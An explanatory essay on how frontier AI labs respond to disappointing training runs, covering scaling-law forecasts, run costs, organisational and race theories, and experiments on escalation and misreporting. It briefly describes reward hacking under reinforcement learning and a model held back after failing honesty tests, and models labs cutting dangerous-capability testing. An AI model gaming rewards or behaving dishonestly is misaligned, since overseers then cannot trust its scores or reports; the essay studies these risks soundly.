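# What AI labs do when an expensive training run disappoints, and what follows for safety

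## What makes a training run disappointing, and what a lab can do next

A training run is one continuous effort to train an AI model on a large computing cluster, usually lasting weeks or months. At the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others), a single large run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Sometimes the resulting model is worse than the lab had planned for, and the lab has to decide what to do with it. The same leaders also decide how long safety testing lasts, which teams get computing time and what a model has to pass before release, so a disappointing run could affect those decisions too. The lab might cut its tests short if it is in a hurry, or use the delay to test more if the model isn't ready. A weaker model is also less dangerous in some ways.

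### Training, and how a lab forecasts the result

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Given the start of a web page or a computer program, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that came next. The loss is the average error of these predictions. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. One of its main tools is reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

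The balance between pretraining and post-training has shifted toward post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributed the model's exam ability mainly to pretraining, since GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models got around 100 times as much compute (the arithmetic that goes into a run) in pretraining as in post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing and spending. Then new methods for training "reasoning" models made post-training far more productive. By Epoch AI's rough figures, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now match one that had needed $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.

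No lab can afford to train the full-size model several times to find out which settings work. It trains a family of small models instead, fits a curve to their losses, and extends the curve to the size it means to build. The curve is a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

L = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, ε is a floor that no amount of scale removes, and the small runs supply the remaining constants. Compute is proportional to p times d, so a lab with a fixed budget has to trade a bigger model against more data. At the best trade, both terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, and the formula reduces to

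L = L0 + A·C^(−a), with a = ικ/(ι + κ)

where C is compute, L0 is the floor again, and A·C^(−a) is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can still remove.

Suppose ι and κ are both 0.1. Then a is 0.05 and L = L0 + A·C^(−0.05). Ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about a million times the compute. The exponent of 0.05 is illustrative, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that the exponent is small in many language-model experiments.

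If a run finishes with its reducible loss 1% above forecast, the compute that should have been enough for that result, C′, satisfies A·C′^(−0.05) = 1.01·A·C^(−0.05). Solving for C′ gives C/1.01^20, or about 0.82C, so the model performs like one trained with about 18% less compute. On a $500 million run, that is about $90 million of wasted computing. A 2% miss is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and a 5% miss to losing more than 60%.

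The same arithmetic makes the forecast sensitive to small errors in the exponent. If a lab estimates an exponent of 0.051 from its small runs when the true value is 0.050, and extends its curve across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, its forecast of the reducible loss will be about 0.9% too low. The big run will miss the forecast by nearly the margin in the example and look like a failure, even though nothing went wrong with it.

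OpenAI successfully extrapolated about that far for GPT-4. It fitted a law of the same form to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, and shortly after the big run started, it predicted the final loss very closely. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve groups of programming problems. Most of those forecasts were good, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI reported this success itself, and nobody outside the company knows how many such forecasts went unpublished.

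Lourie and colleagues worked at a far smaller scale, fitting scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and testing them on a model of 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not fit a usable law. With 64 combinations they could see the law, but it extrapolated weakly, and it became accurate only with 256. They warn that even then, small errors compound when a lab extends the curve. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports a fit that took about 1,000 small models and included an extra term for how model size and data interact.

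A run can also meet its loss forecast exactly and still produce a model that disappoints its users, because many practical tasks don't scale reliably. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study, which found that as few as 39% do.

### Forecast, rival and safety shortfalls

A forecast shortfall is a run whose model is less capable than the lab predicted from smaller runs. Only the lab can be sure of one, because only the lab has the forecast. Outsiders more often hear from a reporter that an employee said a model fell short of expectations, which may be a different thing. In *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a round-up of press reports from late 2024, anonymous staff describe OpenAI's next model as a much smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. They are comparing the gains between successive models. If the newer model's gain also came from a smaller multiple of compute,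 the scaling law would itself predict a smaller gain, and staff could make the same complaint about a run that matched its forecast.

A rival shortfall is a model that improves on its predecessor but trails competitors' models. Outsiders can check for this kind of shortfall, at least on public benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from competing labs. A rival shortfall can occur without any fault in the run, since the forecast may have been right and a competitor may have found a better method or launched first.

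A training run has a safety shortfall when the model is capable enough but fails the lab's own tests of safe or honest behaviour. Scaling laws for loss don't predict this, since a low loss means only that the model predicts text well. The case to examine here is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, discussed later with other models that labs held back in 2026.

One model can fall short in more than one of these ways, and the pressures on the lab differ. Failing an honesty test gives the lab a reason to wait, but if it is also trailing a rival, the pressure to hurry can outweigh that reason.

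### What a large run costs

Six months of training can cost roughly half a billion dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal article about Orion, OpenAI's delayed successor to GPT-4 (Seetharaman, 2024, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*). PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* says the figure is based on public and private estimates of various aspects of the training, so it is a journalist's reconstruction rather than a number from OpenAI's accounts.

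Other estimates land nearby. Epoch AI arrives at $490 million for xAI's Grok 4 by two methods. One multiplies 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour; the other adds the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of electricity. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both lean on the same estimate of chip time, and that estimate comes largely from public statements by xAI which Epoch AI calls "often vague". For GPT-4.5, the model that Orion became, Epoch AI puts the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 chips, the run at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiply the low ends together and the run cost about $130 million; multiply the high ends and it cost about $1.2 billion. (Neither extreme is likely, since all three guesses would have to be off in the same direction.)

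Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of training costs up to July 2026. The most expensive run on the chart is still estimated to have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, though the chart covers only some models. Hundreds of millions is therefore a fairly safe estimate. Half a billion is a reasonable guess for a large run in 2024 or 2025, though it may be off by a factor of two in either direction.

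The final run is also a small part of what a model costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12% and 23%. These figures exclude salaries, and research staff made up 29 to 49% of development cost for the models in an earlier Epoch AI study.

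The labs have also grown. Half a billion dollars is more than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 the company spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so the same loss would be about 5% of that quarter's spending. The newest runs have presumably grown too, but a leading lab can probably now absorb a write-off that might have sunk a lab in 2023, although the lost months are harder to make up.

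### The choices after a shortfall

The lab can continue the run, adding data or fixing faults. In the worked example, closing a 1% gap takes about 22% more compute. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) describes a way to see such a gap before the run ends, by projecting the final loss from the training already completed. In three of four sets of runs, the projection was much closer to the actual final loss than the current loss was. The projection was poor for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained in very large batches, where noise distorted mainly the first 60% of training. This is a drawback because stopping a run saves more money the earlier it happens.

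A lab can restart the run with different data or settings. Because this means paying for the whole run again, it makes sense mainly when more compute won't fix the problem. OpenAI reportedly did at least two large training runs for Orion and hit new problems each time.

It can repair the model in post-training. The figures above make this look like a bargain, but Epoch AI points out that post-training needs a great deal of experiment and high-quality data, and that both the time and the compute go up with the size of the model. So the repair is hardest on exactly the runs that cost the most. Epoch AI's reading of GPT-5 is that OpenAI, under market pressure, put its post-training effort into a smaller model because doing the same to one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long. (This is inference from outside. OpenAI has its own reasons and may have had others, such as the cost of serving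 a large model.)

A lab can use the disappointing model to train smaller, cheaper ones through distillation, in which the smaller models learn from answers or other text that the large model produces. A run that never becomes a product can still recover some of its cost this way, and customers may never know the run happened.

A lab can release a disappointing model under a lesser name. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's attempt at GPT-5. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it charged 15 to 30 times the price of its earlier GPT-4o and had not decided whether to keep offering the model to outside developers in the long term (Fortune, 2025).

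A lab can also shelve the model. Denain and Wu list models that a company trains and never releases among the uses of the other 90% or so of OpenAI's research and development compute, but they can't tell how many there are. This gap affects all the evidence on labs, because the public learns of a shortfall when a lab releases the model anyway or when somebody talks to a reporter. A lab that quietly dropped a weak model and went on testing as before would leave almost no trace.

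### Five routes to safety

The most obvious way a disappointing run can affect safety is by changing how much time is left for testing. A restart or a long repair takes weeks, and if the launch date stays the same, the lab has that much less time for whatever comes last. Safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves in harmful ways, tend to come late because they need something close to the finished model. If the lab delays the launch, testers may gain time instead.

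Compute is another constraint. A lab with spare capacity can use it to supply the extra 22% for a run that fell short. Otherwise, the lab has to take chips from another team, possibly its safety researchers, who need the same chips.

A lab under pressure from a shortfall can also reinterpret or rewrite its safety framework, the written policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. A more respectable justification for easing these standards is the inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause severe harm. A disappointing model makes this claim easier to defend, and sometimes the claim will be true. But a lab that has just missed its target has an interest in believing it, and a model that is weak on commercial benchmarks may still be strong at other tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

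Then there is staff. Managers can move safety researchers on to the repair, and researchers who dislike the new priorities can leave.

A disappointing run can also affect safety by changing a lab's technical direction, which is the easiest effect to overlook because the safety budget can stay the same. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all responded to the weak results of 2024 by shifting from pretraining towards fine-tuning and multi-step reasoning. New methods bring new ways to fail. For example, reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, and using more reinforcement learning creates more opportunities for this to happen.

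### Four questions for each case

The following questions, asked of every case in this order, make it harder to claim without evidence that a lab had a setback and then cut corners, which is easy to do in hindsight.

1. Was there a shortfall? The answer should name which kind, and whether it rests on a document, a benchmark or an anonymous employee.
2. Did practice change after it? This needs a before and an after for the same thing, such as the number of days that testers had with a model. A short test after a bad run proves little if the tests before it were just as short.
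3. Could competition or growth explain the change? Epoch AI has Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A safety team whose budget stayed level while the total quadrupled would see its share fall by three quarters in a year, without any run having disappointed anyone.
4. Was there a consequence for safety? Fewer days of testing are a change in practice and not yet a harm. The answer turns on whether testers missed something they would otherwise have caught, or whether a delay let them catch something they would have missed.

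## What theories of organisations and of races predict

Comparing a lab before and after a shortfall is easier with some idea of what is likely to change. Organisation theorists have argued since the 1960s about what managers do when results disappoint, and economists have modelled what a competitor does when it falls behind. Most of this work is about risk in general, which includes both using an unproven training method and shortening a safety test.

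### Bolder moves: aspiration levels

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, describes how managers judge results against an aspiration level, the performance that their organisation regards as satisfactory. They base this level on the organisation's own past or on its rivals. Managers are content while results stay above it, but a result below it starts problemistic search, the search for a fix. They look close to the symptom first, and if they find nothing there, they look to parts of the firm that are badly placed to defend themselves. In an AI lab, a safety team whose contribution is hard to measure might be one of those parts.

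Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, a study of Japanese shipbuilders, calculate an aspiration level from a firm's own history as a running average:

new level = a × old level + (1 − a) × latest performance

For return on equity, the value of a that best fitted their data was 0.1. A shipbuilder that aspired to a 10% return and earned 5% would therefore aspire to only 5.5% the next year, so the pressure from one bad result would fade quickly. The pressure doesn't fade this way for a lab that measures itself against rivals, because the rivals keep improving. A scaling-law forecast is also a demanding standard, because it rises with the budget for the run.

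Greve (2003), in *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, argues that low performance makes firms spend more on research, because they are searching for a fix, and separately makes managers more tolerant of risk, so they launch what the research produced. Gentry (2012), in *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts*, cites several studies in which firms raised research spending relative to their size when performance fell below aspirations and lowered it when performance was above them. On this theory, a lab whose results fall short of its forecast should spend more on research and be more willing to release something unproven. But in Greve's model, firms also spend more on research when they have money to spare, so a rise in research spending at a fast-growing lab is weak evidence of a reaction to failure.

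### Retrenchment: threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, expected nearly the opposite. A threat is an event that people believe is about to harm their vital interests, according to the definition Amabile and Conti (1999) use in their study of a company that was cutting staff. Staw and colleagues argued that individuals, groups and organisations react to threats similarly. They take in less information, through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer people higher up. Then they fall back on the response they know best.

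The 1981 paper reviews earlier research, including mid-century experiments on stress, and has no new data. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) were still asking researchers to clarify which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

So after the same failed run, aspiration theory predicts a new architecture or an early launch, while threat rigidity predicts that the leadership will cancel side projects and repeat the recipe that worked last time. (Repeating the recipe can look like escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course because of what they have already put in, but the motive is different.)

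Neither prediction is really about safety. A lab can make a bold technical bet and then test the result for months. A rigid lab might keep running its usual safety tests out of habit, or its leaders might be so absorbed in fixing the problem that a tester's warning never reaches them. For safety, not wanting to hear bad news is probably a worse symptom than caution about new methods.

### Near a target and near ruin

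March and Shapira offered a way to reconcile the two theories. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), they concluded that managers pay little attention to estimated probabilities and that their decisions depend heavily on which critical target they are focused on. The "shifting-focus" model that grew out of this work has two such targets, the aspiration level and the survival point, where performance is so bad that the organisation fails. A manager focused on the aspiration level takes more risk as performance falls further below it, in order to close the gap. A manager focused on the survival point takes less risk as performance falls, because each further fall brings the organisation closer to failure.

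An older experiment fits this fairly well. In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980) gave managers choices such as a certain loss of $10 or an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. Of the 224 who gave usable answers, 71% were risk-seeking. One group of 75 made the choices with millions of dollars of company money, and the researchers told them that losing $20 million on one choice could bankrupt the firm. Of these 75, 34 were risk-averse when the firm could survive the loss, and 48 were risk-averse when it might not survive. The money was hypothetical, and more than a third of the group still risked bankrupting the firm.

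Audia and Greve looked for the same pattern in real companies. They reasoned that managers watch whichever is nearer, their aspiration level or the point of failure, and that a company with large resources is further from failure. Their data cover 11 listed shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995. They measured risk by factory expansion, which was hard to undo because the machinery was specialised and the firms guaranteed lifetime employment. As returns fell further below a firm's own past level, the small shipbuilders expanded less. The largest expanded more on some measures and did not clearly react on others. The sample is small and comes from one industry, and the study measures financial risk, not accidents. Data on accidents come from other industries, such as airlines and railways. Still, the result may explain why earlier studies seemed to conflict. Audia and Greve found only six relevant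 studies, four in which firms below their aspiration level took more risk and two in which they took less.

Trailing other shipbuilders had no clear effect. Audia and Greve suggest that managers thought their yards too different to compare, and point to radio broadcasting, where firms are more alike and trailing others had strong effects. AI labs publish scores on the same benchmarks, so they are probably closer to radio stations. Even so, a lab that trails its rivals won't necessarily gamble. Kacperczyk (2015) found that investment fund managers who trailed outside competitors made changes that were not necessarily risky. They took more risk when they trailed other funds inside their own firm, where they feared for their jobs.

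This evidence suggests that a leading lab that can absorb the cost of a failed run will behave like a large shipbuilder, while a start-up whose next round of funding depends on the run will behave like a small one. But the survival point depends partly on what managers believe, so leaders who think their lab cannot survive coming second may feel threatened even with billions in the bank.

### A race in which safety costs speed

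*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When μ is large, differences in capability decide the race, and a team gains little by lowering s.

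Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. On the other side, a team that was going to win anyway (which happens 1/n of the time, with n teams) now wins less safely, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

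s = μ/(e·n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams are perfectly safe, while five teams run a 60% risk of disaster.

A training run ends this ignorance, and in the model that makes things worse. If each team learns its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses

s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a team that turns out to be 20% less capable chooses 20% less safety.

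If everybody knows everybody's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e = 1, a leader whose lead shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 halves its safety. But when it is the second team's run that fails, the lead grows and the race becomes safer. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the overall risk of disaster works out at zero when nobody knows anything, 33% when teams know only their own capability, and 42% when they know everything. (At low values of both μ and e, the last two can change places.)

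This model is very simple. The race happens once, and safety subtracts directly from speed. The model also can't represent the inability argument, because a weak winner with s = 0.4 is exactly as dangerous as a strong winner with the same s.

### Gambling from behind

Luís Cabral's *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (2003) models an endless race in which firms choose between steady and erratic technical progress. It gives conditions under which the leader picks the safe technology and the laggard, with nothing to lose, picks the risky one. Suppose a lab is 10 points behind on the benchmark that matters, with one run left before customers sign their contracts. If both labs use the usual method, it stays 10 points behind and loses. If it instead tries a method equally likely to add or subtract 15 points, it wins half the time. The same gamble would cut the leader's chance of winning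 from 100% to 50%.

In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson reach a similar result for patient players who are far enough ahead or behind. In their model, players' choices change the variance of progress but not its average. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* also finds that the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path, while the leader invests more.

A laggard may even accept worse odds to differ from the leader. If it copies the leader's method, it shares the leader's good and bad luck and stays behind. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, shows that the laggard therefore picks a less promising path that the leader has not taken, and on average falls further back.

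The gambles in these models are on technical progress, and the models don't include accidents. A trailing lab could bet on a strange new architecture and still test it thoroughly. But its existing safety tests may not suit the new method, which is the same danger as in the change of technical direction described earlier.

### When is it worth rushing?

To include accidents again, suppose that winning is worth 100 to a lab, an accident would mean a loss of 200, and rushing raises the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. Rushing then adds 0.05 × 200 = 10 to the lab's expected loss from accidents.

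If rushing brings a loss equivalent to 10 percentage points in a lab's chance of winning, a trailing lab that can raise its chance from 5% to 35% by rushing will do so, because it gains 30 points. A leader that can only go from 80% to 85% won't rush, because the 5 points it gains are fewer than the 10 it loses.

Now suppose that the accident would cost society as a whole 2,000. Rushing then costs 0.05 × 2,000 = 100, which is more than either lab gains, and neither should rush. (The social case for rushing is weaker than even this suggests, because most of what one lab gains in its chance of winning, its rivals lose.)

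With these numbers, a lab breaks even when rushing adds 10 points to its chance of winning. That threshold depends on how dangerous the model is. If a disappointing model is so weak that rushing adds only 2 points of accident risk, the lab's expected loss falls to 4 and even the leader rushes. This is the inability argument, and a lab that made it honestly might be right about its own losses. But society's loss from an accident is 2,000, so those 2 points add an expected social loss of 40, and rushing is still a mistake.

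The other worrying assumption is that rushing gives the trailing lab a 30-point jump. If rushing took the lab only from 5% to 10%, it would gain 5 and lose 10, so it would wait, as the leader does.

### A prize for one lab and a hazard for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a paper from November, builds the gap between private and social cost into a full model of a race. Three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research, keeps 5% for safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months. Safety knowledge accumulates monthly and makes every later stage less dangerous, so going slower can help. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but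 only one lab wins the commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. A common rule that binds every lab would accept the month for a reduction of only r. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which puts the two thresholds at about 8.3% and 0.25%. The racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and run a 6% risk.

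The speed of the race is an input to Gan's model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario whose figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario also gave a 40% risk under a stricter safety regime, which Gan used to set how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan then assumed that racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, and chose the value of κ that produces that share. The paper therefore shows how strongly the prize must attract labs if they race that fast, but it can't show that they do.

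The results also depend on how dangerous the race is. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing threshold drops from 8.3% to 1.7%, and the gap in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, but those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and assuming one should raise the figure.

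The labs in Gan's model are identical and choose their research share once, so none of them has a bad run. The closest case is a lab that deliberately slows almost to a stop. Its rivals then cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Rivals might also cut their research share if they knew that a competitor had stalled.

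The paper's formula for the prize also provides a check on the worked example. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 1.08. The trailing lab would therefore have to save about 31 months to go from 5% to 35%, while the leader needs less than five to go from 80% to 85%. If the trailing lab saved five months, its chance would rise to only about 7%. It would then gain 2 and lose 10, so it would not rush. An extra month raises a lab's chance of winning most when the labs are nearly level. Gan's prize is for the whole takeoff, and customers choosing between this month's models may care about much shorter delays. But trailing labs have a reason to rush only when rushing can greatly raise their chance of winning, and skipping two weeks of tests often won't do that.

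### Tests that fall behind the models

Competition can also weaken safety tests gradually. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, rank tests by the severity of the danger that they can detect, and take the most severe danger detected as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. If the tests detect danger at a steady rate k per unit of severity, a lab will miss a model that is d units past its danger threshold with probability

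e^(−k·d)

With k = 0.5 and a model 5 units past the threshold, the chance of missing the model is about 8%. If the lab has good tests only for the first of those units, and k is 0.1 for the other four, the chance rises to about 40%.

Bova and colleagues then simulate a lab whose investment in new tests falls quickly under market pressure. Its early tests keep working for a while, so its estimates look accurate, but they go badly wrong once its models outgrow those tests. The paper assumes the fall in investment and cites race models to support it, so the simulation is not evidence that a disappointing run makes a lab spend less on tests. It does show how the effects of spending less could be delayed. A lab that stops building tests after a failed run may have a clean record on that model and miss something in the next one or the one after.

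The same mechanism can work in a lab's favour. If capability falls short of the forecast while the lab keeps building safety tests, the tests could catch up, provided that the lab doesn't reassign its testers to fixing the training run. Bova and colleagues also warn that developers tend to dismiss early signs of danger as false alarms when a deadline is close, and that this deadline can be a guess at a rival's release date.

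The table sets out what each theory predicts and what would count against it.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration levels (Greve) | After a shortfall, the lab spends more on research and launches less proven models | Labs without a shortfall do the same |
| Shifting focus (March and Shapira) | Well-funded labs gamble after a shortfall; labs close to failure retrench | Rich and poor labs react alike |
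| Threat rigidity (Staw and colleagues) | Fewer people decide, fewer warnings reach them, and the lab repeats its last successful recipe | Leaders consult more widely or change method |
| Safety against speed (Armstrong and colleagues) | The leader tests less when its lead shrinks and more when a rival's run fails | Testing time does not vary with the lead |
| Choice of variance (Cabral) | Trailing labs turn to unproven methods; leaders keep to proven ones | Trailing labs copy the leader |
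| Private accident cost (worked example) | A trailing lab rushes if that could close much of the gap; a clear leader waits | Clear leaders rush as often as trailing labs |
| Prize and shared hazard (Gan) | Labs hurry whether or not a run disappoints, and one lab's restraint slows the others only partly | Rivals fully match one lab's restraint without a binding rule |
| Falling investment in tests (Bova and colleagues) | A lab that stops building new tests misses dangers in later models | Detection stays good for several models after the cut |

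## Experiments on people who have missed a goal

When a training run goes badly, other things at the lab are usually changing too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the bad result. Psychologists can do this in experiments by randomly choosing who gets bad news. They have mostly tested students, and have studied two reactions that matter for AI labs: putting more money into the failing project and misreporting the result.

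### More money for a failing project

Barry Staw, who later co-wrote the paper on threat rigidity, published the best-known of these experiments in 1976 as *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy*. Business undergraduates played a senior executive at a fictional company with falling earnings. They read ten years of figures and gave $10 million in extra research and development money to one of its two divisions. A separate group skipped this decision and read that another executive had made it. The case then moved ahead five years, and some students learned that the funded division had returned to profit while the other sank further into loss. The rest learned the opposite. Everyone then divided another $20 million between the divisions.

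*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reused Staw's case materials. It reports that students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) into their division if it had done badly, and 46.0% (about $9.2 million) if it had done well. The gap was smaller among students who had inherited the first choice.

This is escalation of commitment, and the usual explanation for it is self-justification. Bad results threaten people's view of themselves as competent, and investing more gives them a chance to prove they were right. In their encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, Kelly and Milkman add that people take unwise risks to avoid locking in a loss and fear looking inconsistent to others.

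Later researchers have had trouble repeating Staw's result. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek gave 365 business students, all responsible for the first choice, a version of the decision about advertising or product design. On average, the students put 54.1% of the money into their original division after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. Two of the seven comparisons showed a difference in the direction Staw found, but neither was statistically significant. The same paper describes an earlier repeat of the research and development version, in which 96 people reinvested only 46% after bad results.

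Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran Staw's version in Polish, also with 365 people. Their participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. The researchers left out one part of the original, in which the students who had made the first choice justified it in writing. Writing down reasons could well strengthen a commitment, though the students in the advertising study also explained their choices in writing and did not escalate.

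Some of the evidence is positive. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, pooled earlier studies and found that people responsible for the first decision did escalate more on average. A pooled average can be too high if failed experiments go unpublished, as has happened with drug trials. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plan before collecting data, found "partial support" for Staw.

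Staw's task also doesn't meet Kelly and Milkman's definition of escalation, which requires objective evidence that carrying on is unwise. His students had no such evidence. In the advertising version, the failing division lost $4.16 million in its last year, while the recovering one earned $1.28 million on sales of $910 million. Students couldn't tell from these figures what another $20 million would earn in either division, so backing the failing one could have been right. In one of the later experiments, 61% of participants said they wanted more information.

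*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) avoided this problem by using a choice with a correct answer. People worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a clearly better one, but 23% kept the worse ticket. People tend to overvalue things because they own them, but that explained only about a third of the effect. So some people do stick with a worse option because of what they have already put into it. How often executives do this, and whether personal responsibility is the main reason, is less certain than the fame of Staw's study suggests.

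### False reports after a near miss

Escalation can cost a lab money and take chips from other teams. Misreporting is a more direct threat to safety, because a lab usually grades its own safety tests.

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, asked 154 undergraduates to make as many words as they could from seven letters in one minute, for seven rounds. One group simply did its best. A second had a goal of nine words a round, which only about one in ten people had reached in a pilot. Students in the third had the same goal and earned $2 each time they reached it. Afterwards the students checked their own work with a dictionary, reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round and, in the paid group, took their earnings from an envelope. They believed that nobody could link their reports to their workbooks, but the researchers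 could match the two without learning anyone's name, because each student's final round used a unique set of letters.

| | No goal | Goal only | Goal with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Average share of missed rounds overstated | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Overstated when one word short | 15% (4 of 27 rounds) | 34% (10 of 29) | 48% (16 of 33) |

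Most students were honest. Those who sometimes overstated their results were closer to the goal when they lied, averaging 7.46 valid words in those rounds and 5.00 in the missed rounds they reported truthfully. A small lie is easier to justify, and a near miss is probably more painful to admit.

The result for the paid goal is fairly solid. The result for the unpaid goal is weaker, because the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. The gap between 10.5% and 22.7% would not be significant by the usual standard on an ordinary two-sided test. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not significant either.

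Some of these overstatements may not have been deliberate lies. A student who had listed nine words, one of them doubtful, could reach the goal by deciding that the doubtful one counted. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that careless students would understate their results as often as they overstated them, but students with goals overstated more often. That rules out random slips as the explanation, though students may still have judged doubtful words in their own favor. In the paid group, only one student took a dollar that his or her own report did not justify. The others who took unearned money had first reported reaching a goal they had missed.

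A lab could do something similar without anyone faking a score. Suppose a model must answer 95% of test questions honestly and manages 94%. Someone rereads the questions it failed and decides that a few were unfair. That may be true, but nobody would have reread them if the model had scored 96%. If labs behave like these students, they will reinterpret near misses more often than large ones.

Schweitzer and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker where other people can check the result, which outsiders often can't do for a lab's internal safety tests. The wider case against goals is in dispute. *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) is a reply to Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the leading advocates of goal setting, and compares goals to a strong medicine that needs careful prescription.

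### Which remedies work

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin showed managers poor results from a hypothetical product launch and asked them whether to withdraw the product. Many kept it going when the figures favoured stopping. Committing to a stopping rule before the launch reduced this, as did giving the decision to somebody new.

A stopping rule helps because people set its threshold before they have a failure to explain away. A lab's safety framework can help in the same way, although the leaders it is meant to restrain can usually rewrite it. The experiment with words suggests another weakness, because a pass mark is also a goal that people can narrowly miss. A stopping rule is safer when someone with no stake in the launch scores the results.

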